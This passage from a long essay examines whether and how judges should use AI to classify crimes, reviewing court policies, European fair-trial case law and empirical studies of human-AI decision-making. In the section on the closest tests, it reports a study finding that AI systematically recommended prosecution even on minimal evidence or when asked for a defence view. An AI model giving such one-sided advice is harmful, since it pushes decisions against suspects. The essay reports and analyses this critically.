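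Some Indian High Courts have avoided this problem by keeping AI out of the decision. *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) reports that Gujarat's April 2026 policy bars judges from using AI in any form of decision-making. National Herald's *Gujarat HC bars AI from judicial decision-making, drafting of orders and judgments* adds that the ban covers interpreting the law and evaluating evidence or facts. So a judge in Gujarat could not ask a program whether pulling a phone from someone's hand is robbery. Violations can lead to disciplinary sanctions, according to Universidad de los Andes' summary in *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial and Court Administration*. In Punjab and Haryana, the Chief Justice directed judges not to use tools such as ChatGPT even for legal research, News Arena India reports.

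Such a ban is easy to understand but probably hard to enforce, since a judge can consult a chatbot on her own phone. It also gives up a possible benefit, because a program might notice a fact the judge overlooked, such as the identical phone in the man's coat.

### International guidance

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced both binding and advisory texts. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding treaty on AI, and 16 countries had signed it by July 2025. States that ratify it must keep AI from undermining judicial independence and access to justice, but these duties are too general to settle what a program may do in the phone case.

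The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), are more specific. They would confine AI to auxiliary or preparatory work. Under the guidelines, judges should not delegate legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to AI, and they should be able to opt out of receiving its suggestions. Cases that call for a new interpretation of the law should not go to AI at all. That might exclude AI from the first case on whether a cigarette between two fingers can be taken by "force", but not from later cases on the same question.

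The guidelines are not quite consistent about serious crimes. One paragraph requires "full human judicial intervention" in cases that may lead to imprisonment and limits AI there to technical support. On that wording, a program could transcribe the hearing in the phone case but could hardly suggest "robbery". Under a later paragraph, AI recommendations that affect a person's liberty should come with readable explanations and receive comprehensive human review. These safeguards would be unnecessary if courts never received such recommendations. The guidelines concern generative AI, meaning systems that write text, so a court that used a text classifier instead could argue that most of this advice did not apply.

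Satterthwaite (2025), the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, takes a firmer position in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, arguing that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most countries, guarantees the right to such a tribunal. The requirement that the judge be human is her interpretation, which carries weight but binds no court. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some said that a defendant's dignity depends on a human deciding his guilt, and others said that AI cannot give a reasoned decision because it cannot reason.

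She does not specify when the defendant must have access to this judge. A state could let a program classify minor thefts and offer a human judge on appeal. Her insistence that humans make the final decision counts against that arrangement. So does the burden of appealing, which would deter many defendants in minor cases.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, launched its own guidelines for courts in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles, emphasise human oversight and systems that outsiders can audit, and serve as a benchmark for national standards. They too are only advice, but many courts have no other guidance. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI for work, while only 9% said their organisation had issued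 guidelines on it.

### Independence and reasons

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial and binds every member of the Council of Europe. It applies to any method of classifying a crime, so it already limits what courts can do with AI.

A tribunal has to be independent, so a justice ministry may not order a judge to treat snatching as robbery. By supplying a program that tends to classify doubtful cases as robbery, the ministry could have much the same effect without giving any order, and perhaps without intending to. Satterthwaite therefore wants judges to control the choice of tools. CEPEJ treats pressure from the technology itself as a threat to independence and advises against designing models to be as persuasive as possible.

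Courts must also give reasons. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights required national courts to state the grounds of their decisions clearly enough for the defendant to use his right of appeal. It does not require reasons from juries, but in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) it held that the accused must be able to understand the verdict, for example from the indictment and the questions put to the jury. A judge who wrote only that the program had classified the act as robbery would not meet the *Hadjianastassiou* standard. She has to explain what force was used and which evidence proves it.

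The duty is harder to meet if judges must also explain why they disagree with a program. Satterthwaite cites UNESCO's warning that judges might end up justifying why they did not follow the system instead of explaining their decision. CEPEJ therefore advises that judges should not have to give specific reasons for departing from an AI's recommendation. Russia, which left the Council of Europe in 2022, may be moving toward requiring such reasons, if Kommersant's account of its plans is right. A record of disagreements would help researchers find errors in a program, which is an argument for requiring reasons even though doing so gives busy judges an incentive to agree.

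### Notice when the offence changes

The leading European case on reclassification is *Pélissier and Sassi v. France* (1999). Prosecutors charged two men with criminal bankruptcy, and the trial court acquitted them. The appeal court then convicted them of aiding and abetting criminal bankruptcy, a form of liability that nobody had raised against them before the judgment.

The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. An accused person has a right to know both the acts alleged against him and their legal classification. The French court could reclassify the facts, but it had to let the men defend themselves against the new classification in a practical and effective way, and in good time. The European Court rejected the French government's argument that the new accusation was already part of the old one, because aiding and abetting had elements of its own. It did not ask whether a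 different defence would have succeeded, since it was enough that the men could plausibly have raised one.

A later review can sometimes make up for a lack of notice. In *Dallos v. Hungary* (2001), an appeal court changed embezzlement to fraud without warning, but the Court found no violation because Hungary's Supreme Court had then considered the man's defence against the new offence in full. Notice also matters less when the accused knew from the start that the disputed point was part of the case. In *De Salvador Torres v. Spain* (1996), a hospital administrator convicted of embezzlement complained that the courts had increased his sentence because he held a public position. The Court replied that his position had been part of the accusation all along.

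Suppose the man in the phone case stands trial for theft. His lawyer argues that he thought the phone was his and asks nothing about the woman's grip, because it is irrelevant to theft. A program reads the transcript and suggests "robbery". If the judge agrees, she must tell the defence that force is now in issue and allow time to recall the woman or find a witness. She has this duty whether the idea came from the prosecutor, the program or herself. A change from robbery to theft would usually need less notice, because robbery includes theft and the man would already have had to defend himself against it.

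The European cases do not settle whether the defence should also learn that a program prompted the change, and judges do not normally disclose notes from their clerks. But knowing this could help the defence. If the program's suggestion rests on a police officer's wording and not the woman's, the defence needs to know before it questions her. CEPEJ advises that parties have a right to know which elements of a judicial decision AI has assisted. For reclassification, that information would be of little use if it came only with the judgment. The Convention requires an effective defence, so the better reading is that the judge should disclose the suggestion, and the passages it relied on, when she gives notice of the new offence.

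Suggestions that the judge rejects are harder to handle. If the program proposes "robbery" and she privately disagrees, disclosing the suggestion could prompt the prosecutor to ask for the heavier charge. But if she keeps it secret, the defence will never learn that she saw a suggestion that might have influenced her view of the man. None of the texts above deals expressly with this problem.

Deviation warnings pose a timing problem because the parties have usually finished presenting their cases by the time the judge has a draft. A judge who changed "theft" to "robbery" in response to a warning, without reopening the hearing, would repeat the French court's mistake.

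### Can a court consult a secret method?

The American sentencing case *State v. Loomis* (2016) suggests one answer. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered COMPAS, a risk assessment tool whose maker kept its method a trade secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge referred to his high risk scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighed the information about him.

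The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the scores and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS as long as the scores did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. Among other things, the warnings had to mention that the method was secret, that the scores described groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool rated minority defendants.

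This reasoning suits classification better than sentencing in one respect. A judge can read the definition of robbery and decide from the evidence whether a man used force, but she cannot verify a prediction that he will reoffend. The AI's secret method matters less if her own reasons are enough to justify the classification.

In another respect it suits classification worse, because a risk score is one consideration among several, whereas "robbery" is a complete answer to the question before the court. A warning that the method is secret does not tell the defence which facts the program missed. Jeopardising the defence in this way would be hard to reconcile with European fair-trial law, and CEPEJ advises courts to use only models that show how they reach their results. Few current language models could meet that standard, since the explanation a model writes may not describe how it reached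 its answer.

### How much checking makes the decision the judge's own?

Under all the texts that allow AI to take part in the decision, the judge must remain responsible. The texts differ in their legal force and in what the judge has to do.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with the relevant duties starting on 2 December 2027 | To be able to understand and override the output |
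| Supreme People's Court, 2022 opinions | Court policy | To treat the output as reference only |
| CEPEJ guidelines | Advice | To review every output thoroughly before using it |
| Satterthwaite's report | Advice | To make the final decision herself |
| Supreme Court of India, draft | None until adopted | To take reasonable care to verify the output |
| Gujarat High Court policy | Binding on the state's judges | Not to use AI in the decision |

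"Thoroughly" and "reasonable care" are open-textured terms, like "force", and these texts do not define them. The Indian draft lets the responsible officer skip verification if she records her reasons in writing. It does not list acceptable reasons, so a heavy caseload might count.

On the loosest reading, a decision is the judge's own if she had the power to reject the program's answer. A judge who signs a drafted robbery conviction without reading it would meet that test, so her responsibility would be a formality. On the strictest reading, she must classify the crime from the file as if the program did not exist. Satterthwaite calls verification a "myth" because repeating the program's work would cancel the time it saves, and because a judge cannot look inside the program to see whether flawed data influenced it.

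A more workable standard would require the judge to decide each disputed element from the evidence. In the phone case, she would read both statements on the man's belief and the woman's grip, and watch the footage, but would not need to recheck who made the phone. This standard fails if the program also determines which elements are in dispute. A summary that leaves out the identical phone makes the man's belief look invented, and the judge may see no reason to open the original file. Satterthwaite cites this kind of omission as an example of how a tool that only assists can still interfere with a decision.

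European data-protection law may eventually provide a firmer test. A 2016 EU directive on personal data in criminal matters prohibits decisions that adversely affect a person and are based *solely* on automated processing, unless the law authorises them with safeguards that include a right to human intervention. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and a court might not extend the ruling to criminal judgments. If it did, a judge who nearly always adopted the offence the program proposed could no longer rely on her signature alone to show that the decision was not solely automated.

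The defence would still have to prove how closely the judge had looked, and a signed judgment doesn't show how long she spent on the file. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log their operation, but the logs need not record what the judge read. Courts and other users have to keep the logs for at least six months, but an appeal can easily take longer.

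## Does a judge with an AI decide better than either alone?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether judges classify crimes more accurately with an AI's help. In other kinds of work, a person with an AI usually does better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Evidence from courts is limited and mixed. Risk scores have changed bail and sentencing decisions very little, but law students who checked debt cases against a list of legal requirements were faster and more accurate with an AI.

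### Good predictions and good decisions

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment tools in criminal courts. They ask how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens when judges use it. They compare these questions to the stages of drug testing, in which a drug must be shown to be safe, then better than the existing treatment, and then useful to patients on a large scale.

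High accuracy doesn't show that a program is better than judges or that it improves their decisions. A program that names the right charge in nine cases out of ten may still be less accurate than judges, since nobody seems to have given judges the same test. Even a program that is more accurate than judges may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong.

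The judge and the program also have different information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a tool uses only what someone has recorded, while a judge also notices things that nobody wrote down. In the phone case, the judge might see the woman show with her hand how she was holding the phone. The judge might also notice that the defendant is sullen, which is irrelevant to the question of force. Ideally, the pair would combine the judge's extra information with the program's consistency.

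An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a judge and a program each classify the same 100 cases as theft or robbery, and every case has a right answer. The program gets 90 right and the judge gets 85. They are both right in 77 cases and both wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 21, of which the program gets 13 right and the judge gets 8. The judge then sees the program's answers and settles the disagreements.

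| How she settles the 21 disagreements | Cases right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| She always keeps her own answer | 85 |
| She tosses a coin | 87.5 on average |
| She always accepts the program's answer | 90 |
| She always picks the right answer | 98 |

To beat the program, she has to settle at least 14 of the 21 cases correctly. She therefore has to be good at recognising the program's mistakes, even though her own first answer in these cases was usually wrong.

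### Pairs of people and AI in other work

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of one alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

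The pairs did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) on tasks that involved choosing from fixed options, as a judge does when choosing between theft and robbery. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance.

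The result depended heavily on who was better alone. Adding AI produced a gain over both when people were better (g = 0.46), but adding a person produced a loss compared with the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows this pattern, using the same interface for each task and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

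Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

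The two analyses differ on whether the AI's explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The later result is exploratory, and the experiments that included explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The bird and hotel results suggest that pairing a judge with a program could help more with some elements of an offence than with others. A judge is probably better than a program at deciding whether the man in the phone case sincerely believed the phone was his, since she hears him testify. A program may be better at remembering a rarely used provision. The results also suggest that as programs improve, a judge who can override them is more likely to make the answers less accurate. There are other reasons to want a human judge, but keeping her would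 then reduce accuracy.

### The closest tests

Some recent studies examine tasks close to classification rather than classification itself. Jeong and Lee had police investigators assess whether the arguments their program generated were legally valid, but did not measure whether the program helped the investigators decide cases better. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, report that some American prosecutors' offices already use AI to draft charging documents. In their own large experiment, AI systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal, the police had clearly violated the constitution, or the prompt asked for a defence perspective. They warn that such advice could make prosecutors harsher. If a program's mistakes all favour prosecution, they don't average out, and trusting the program too much harms suspects in particular.

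The nearest experiment to classification comes from American civil courts. If a person sued for a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment. The court should first check that the claim meets legal requirements, such as proof of the amount owed and a last payment recent enough for the creditor still to sue. This resembles checking the elements of an offence, because the court has to test each requirement against the file and a single failure can defeat the claim. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 randomly chosen requests, all of which the court had granted, and found serious defects in six.

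Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each requirement, it extracts relevant quotations and tables from the file and confirms that they appear there before recommending "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the passages. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen group of the students had access to the assistant. The table shows accuracy on five of the seven requirements.

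| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Across all seven requirements, accuracy averaged about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for students with the assistant. Students with the assistant spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. They were more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven, but by so little that chance could explain it. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

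This is the best evidence that an AI can help people apply legal requirements to a file, but the experiment's design makes the result less certain. The website marked any requirement a student had not reached in time as "satisfied", so part of the difference in accuracy may reflect speed. Few cases had defects, so some percentages are based on a small number of claims. Aided students caught about 17 of 18 claims that asked for too much money (94%), and unaided students caught about 11 of 18 (61%). The participants were also new to the work, unlike court staff.

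Four of the seven requirements involved searching the file for specific facts, such as a date or an address. Worledge and colleagues say that tracing who had owned the debt took more reasoning, and both groups found only half of the six cases that were defective on that requirement. In the phone case, an assistant like this might help a judge find every passage about the woman's grip. The experiment gives little reason to think it would help her decide whether breaking that grip was "force". The experiment also included no argument from the other side, because the defendant has not appeared in default cases.

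### Serving judges with a language model

The largest trial with serving judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), took place in Pakistan. It tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search of about 128,000 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, roughly half of the country's total, to three groups. The first group of 1,197 received the chatbot and training in using it for judicial work, the second group of 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 received only the general course.

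Training strongly affected how much judges used the chatbot. Judges with the tailored training submitted about 212 more prompts than the group without the chatbot, while those with the general course submitted only about 25 more. Courts also resolved more cases when more of their judges had received the chatbot and tailored training. In a district with the median share of such judges, the estimated increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

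The evidence on quality is weaker. The rate of appeals barely changed and may have fallen slightly. Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the trial began. It picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and tailored training, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with its choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

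None of this shows that the judges chose the right offence more often. A defendant wrongly convicted of robbery may be unable to afford an appeal, and decisions by the higher courts will take years. A GPT model may also give higher ratings to prose that another GPT model helped to write, although the lawyers' ratings make this less of a worry. The estimate for resolved cases compares districts and covers less than a year after the first judges' training, so it is less reliable than a direct comparison of individual judges.

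The chat logs give some idea of how a chatbot might affect classification. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, they asked for something closer to the decision itself, such as an assessment of the right outcome, or reasoning or an order written with little input from them. A judge who asked JudgeGPT whether a snatching was robbery could be making either kind of request, depending on her wording, but she would not be sharing the decision in the sense used here.

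### Bail and sentencing scores

The longest record of judges working with computed advice comes from bail and sentencing in the United States. This record does not cover classifying crimes, and most of the tools are much simpler than a language model. For example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for nine factors to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime before trial.

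A much-cited 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made such tools look promising. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, it compared bail judges' decisions with those of a machine-learning program. In simulations, following the program could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial (mostly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous, so misclassifying a crime can do harm well before trial.

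The simulations assumed that judges would follow the program, but real judges often didn't. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that bail practice changed markedly at first, but releases rose only a little and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial rose slightly.

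Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's 2024 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, estimated that if judges had always followed the score, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have been in prison and reoffending would have been slightly higher. Judges often departed from the score, and its influence declined over time. A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, while Black defendants received longer sentences.

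Those two studies compared decisions before and after a reform, so other changes could have affected the results. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided this problem by analysing a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge in each case saw the PSA's recommendation. The trial, which Kosuke Imai and colleagues first analysed in 2023, covered 1,891 cases. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more accurate than those made without it.

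The judges might have made many of the same decisions anyway, so the 70% figure does not measure the PSA's influence. Following the PSA alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would not have reoffended. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people who outperformed the AI usually did better with its help, but these judges did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably large, though it could still have missed a small effect.

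### Overrides and automation bias

A judge who overrides the AI's answer can correct a mistake or introduce one. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides by 62 bail judges, using the random assignment of cases to compare the judges fairly. They found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better.

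The better judges seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked, and used it well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave. With so few judges the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the invented example above, in which the result depended on how well the judge settled disagreements.

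Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available studies do not show judges relying too much on risk scores, which should ease fears of automation bias. That seems right for the scores they reviewed, but it is less reassuring about a language model that suggests "robbery" and gives three paragraphs of reasons, because written reasons may persuade a judge when a number would not. Frequent overrides also do not show that judges are checking well, since the judges studied by Angelova and colleagues overrode the algorithm often and mostly badly.

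Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, cite several studies in which people were poor at judging an algorithm's predictions and deciding when to override them. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people estimated a defendant's risk, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then change their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was better than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's answer worse.

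They then tested a program that offered advice only when it predicted that the advice would improve the person's estimate. Their 1,096 online participants, who were not judges, each estimated the risk of 50 real defendants. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.719 without advice, 0.770 when they always saw it and 0.781 when the program chose when to show it. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. For another group, the researchers used the known outcomes to show advice only when the algorithm's estimate was closer than the person's. That group scored 0.825, better than the algorithm alone, so the participants' own estimates contained information that the algorithm's lacked.

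The selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Participants who received it wrongly rated fewer people as likely to break their release conditions than participants without advice did (23% instead of 53%), but they missed more of those who did break them (51% instead of 36%). A program that helps classify crimes could similarly reduce wrongful findings of robbery while increasing the number of real robberies that courts call theft, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this change.

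### Classification has no later outcome

Bail results may not carry over to classification, mainly because researchers can partly check a bail decision against later events. They can find out whether a released defendant came back to court, but they cannot see what a jailed defendant would have done, and many crimes go unreported. Nothing that happens after a trial shows whether pulling a phone from a woman's hand was robbery, so researchers can only compare the judge's answer with what other lawyers think.

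The datasets used for charge prediction do not solve this, because they come from court judgments, as Lu and colleagues note. If a program proposes "robbery" and the judge convicts of theft, the record will treat theft as correct and her override as a good one, but if she had accepted the suggestion, it would treat robbery as correct. Angelova and colleagues' method would not work here, since it needs an outcome that neither the judge nor the algorithm decides.

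Worledge and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having three trained research assistants check each file independently and taking the majority's answer. After allowing for chance, the assistants agreed only moderately, even on matters such as the amount of a debt. Lawyers would presumably disagree more about "force". A majority answer would also be misleading in a case like *Martins*, where the law allowed either answer. Researchers could instead ask lawyers which classifications are defensible and count only other classifications as errors, but this would not show which defensible answer is better.

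An AI might also be more useful for classification than for bail, because a judge can check much of its answer against the file. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when people can verify an answer faster than they can find it themselves. Some elements of an offence, such as the value of the goods, meet that condition.

A judge can also have good reasons to override an AI in sentencing that would not justify overriding it in classification. She may show leniency to a young defendant with a high risk score, because predicting crime is not her only task. This leniency can be correct even though it makes the judge and AI together look less accurate. But she would be wrong to classify his robbery as theft because he was young.

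### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that they depend on people noticing and correcting an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people do badly. The policies nevertheless reassure the public that a person is in charge. Governments can then adopt poor or controversial tools that they could not otherwise justify, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who was supposed to catch it.

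In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court trusted judges to heed written warnings about a secret risk score, without asking for evidence that judges who read them disregard bad scores. A court could use the same reasoning to adopt a program that suggests offences. If the program often mistook snatching for robbery, the judge who signed the conviction would be responsible.

Green, who does not want the algorithm to decide alone, proposes that an agency should first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that the kind of oversight it plans works in practice. The public, or a body answerable to it, should then be able to review that evidence before the agency may use the tool.

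Human oversight sometimes works. The law students caught most of their assistant's errors, probably helped by the links to the file. This result supports Green's proposal more than it refutes him, because the experiment is the kind of evidence he wants governments to produce. Courts in Shanghai and Suzhou do not appear to have published anything comparable about classification.

A judge also does more than catch errors. She hears the defence, gives reasons and answers for the conviction, all of which are valuable even if she doesn't improve accuracy. Green's objection still applies if a court uses her presence to excuse a tool that is often wrong. A defendant wrongly convicted of robbery is entitled to a judge who answers for the mistake, but he would have been better off if the program had not made the mistake more likely.

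The harder objection to Green is that unaided courts also make mistakes, and nobody requires them to prove their accuracy to keep working. The Los Angeles court approved six seriously defective claims out of 92 without any AI. If a tool would have caught most of them, each year spent waiting for proof also harms people. Pakistan's courts avoided some of this delay by testing JudgeGPT as they introduced it. A court could do the same with a program that suggests offences, if it also paid independent lawyers to classify a sample of the cases without seeing the program's suggestions or the judge's decisions.

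## Who should do what, and who checks whom?

A judge and an AI can share the classification of a crime in at least five ways. The AI can advise first, or the judge can decide first and have the AI check her draft. They can divide the steps of the decision, or divide the cases so that the AI handles the simple ones. They can also both classify every case separately, with a review whenever they disagree. The choice affects which mistakes anyone will notice, even if neither of them gets better at the task.

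### Five ways to share the work

Most existing systems, including Shanghai's, give the AI's answer first, as Shepitko's proposed workstation would have done. Caterini (2021), in *AI under the test of "beyond any reasonable doubt"*, also prefers this order, though with an unusual rule about which answer the AI should give. This order probably saves the most time, since the judge starts with a provision and some similar cases. But she may never form her own view to compare with the AI's, and Shanghai's prosecutors found it hard to depart from a recommended sentence once they had seen it.

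*AR-BENCH*, which a member of Beijing's procuratorate co-wrote, supports the opposite order, in which the AI looks for errors after the court has decided. Appeals in China rose by 65.8% between 2015 and 2024, and a program might show which judgments should be reviewed. Russia's planned software would check earlier, while the judge is still drafting. This order lets the judge form her own view first, but it saves her no time, and she may be reluctant to reopen a decision she has already written up.

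Karsai breaks a trial into eight kinds of decision and asks whether an algorithm could help with each. She would consider AI for recognising counterfeit goods in images, checking that a judgment contains its compulsory parts, calculating costs and drafting text. The judge alone would interpret the law and apply it to the facts, which includes choosing between theft and robbery. She calls AI "out of the question" for applying the law.

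One of her reasons is that AI cannot understand the meaning of a legal text. But programs now choose the same charge as the court so often that this reason doesn't settle the matter, whatever "understand" means here. Her other reason does not depend on how good the program is. A program that applies the law has a reading of "force" built in and uses it in every case, so whoever builds the program is in effect making law. Her division of the work is weak, however, where a program helps with the facts. If it condenses the woman's statement to "he pulled the phone from her hand", it leaves out the woman's grip on the phone, and the judge may have little left to decide.

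Chinese courts received 5.35 million cases in 2000 and 28 million in 2018. *Human Judges in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* proposes giving AI the simple cases and routine work so that judges can concentrate on the difficult cases. Papysheva, in *Limits of Admissibility of the Participation of Artificial Intelligence*, also expects such help to free judges' time and attention, though she calls replacing the judge dangerous. Some Chinese courts already use software that estimates how much work a case will take based on its features.

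The article gives traffic damage, bank loans and requests for government information as examples of cases that suit automatic drafting, but none of these is a criminal case. In criminal cases, deciding whether a case is simple can require classifying the crime first. For example, a phone snatching that looks like simple theft may be a different offence, depending on how tightly the owner was holding the phone. Sorting by guilty plea is easier, but a defendant can plead guilty to the wrong offence.

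The remaining arrangement is double classification, in which the judge and the AI classify the crime separately and a disagreement triggers a review. Breast-screening services in Britain work in much the same way, with two people reading each X-ray and others settling any disagreement. Worledge and colleagues also had three research assistants answer independently to establish the right result in their debt cases. Double classification takes the most effort, because the judge does all her usual work and someone else has to review the disagreements.

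### The reading most favourable to the defendant

Caterini, a professor of criminal law at the University of Calabria, argues that if a program proposes the most common answer when precedents conflict, it applies the civil standard of "more likely than not", whereas criminal courts require proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He would apply the criminal standard to doubts about the law as well as the facts, so that the program proposes the plausible reading most favourable to the defendant, however rare it is.

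Suppose nine earlier decisions treated a tug on a phone as force and one did not. A program that follows the majority would propose robbery, but Caterini's would propose theft unless the tenth decision was plainly unsound. A judge who accepts that proposal could give short reasons that refer to the AI's analysis of the precedents. If she prefers robbery, she must explain why the milder reading is implausible, not just show that a tug can be force.

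He relies partly on a 2016 EU directive under which any doubt about guilt benefits the accused. His reading is bold because the article he cites concerns the burden of proof. He has firmer support in the American "rule of lenity", under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and Us describes a similar rule for classification in Ukraine.

The proposal has an advantage over other systems that give the AI's answer first, because a tired judge who accepts the suggestion without thinking will usually err in the defendant's favour. It also partly avoids the objection to making judges explain why they disagree with a program. Only a judge who chooses the harsher offence has to write more, and she owes the defendant thorough reasons anyway.

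But one lenient decision could prevail over nine careful ones. Every judge who then accepted the AI's proposal would add another lenient precedent, until a view that few courts had held became the usual one. Parliament has reasons for punishing robbery more heavily than theft, and victims also have an interest in the right label. And if the program decides what is "plausible", the judge loses much of the power that Caterini wants judges to keep.

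His rule would not help with the man's claim that he thought the phone was his, because that raises a doubt about the evidence, not the meaning of the law. It would work best in cases like *Martins*, where the law allows either answer and the court needs a principled way to choose.

### How the order changes the errors

Take again the invented judge who classifies 85% of theft and robbery cases correctly by herself, and the AI that gets 90% right. Suppose their errors are independent, which means the judge is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong. The possible results are:

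- Both right: 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%
- Both wrong: 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%
- Only the AI right: 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5%
- Only the judge right: 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5%

The AI and the human judge disagree in 22% of cases. When both are wrong, they always give the same answer because there are only two offences to choose from, so nothing alerts anyone to the mistake.

Now suppose the judge sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, whether or not it is right. Her answer changes from wrong to right in 6.75% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.25%, so her accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%. But she and the AI now agree on the wrong offence in 5.75% of cases, made up of that 4.25% and the 1.5% in which both were already wrong.

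| Result | Separate answers | AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on the right offence | 76.5% | 83.25% |
| They agree on the wrong offence | 1.5% | 5.75% |
| They disagree | 22% | 11% |

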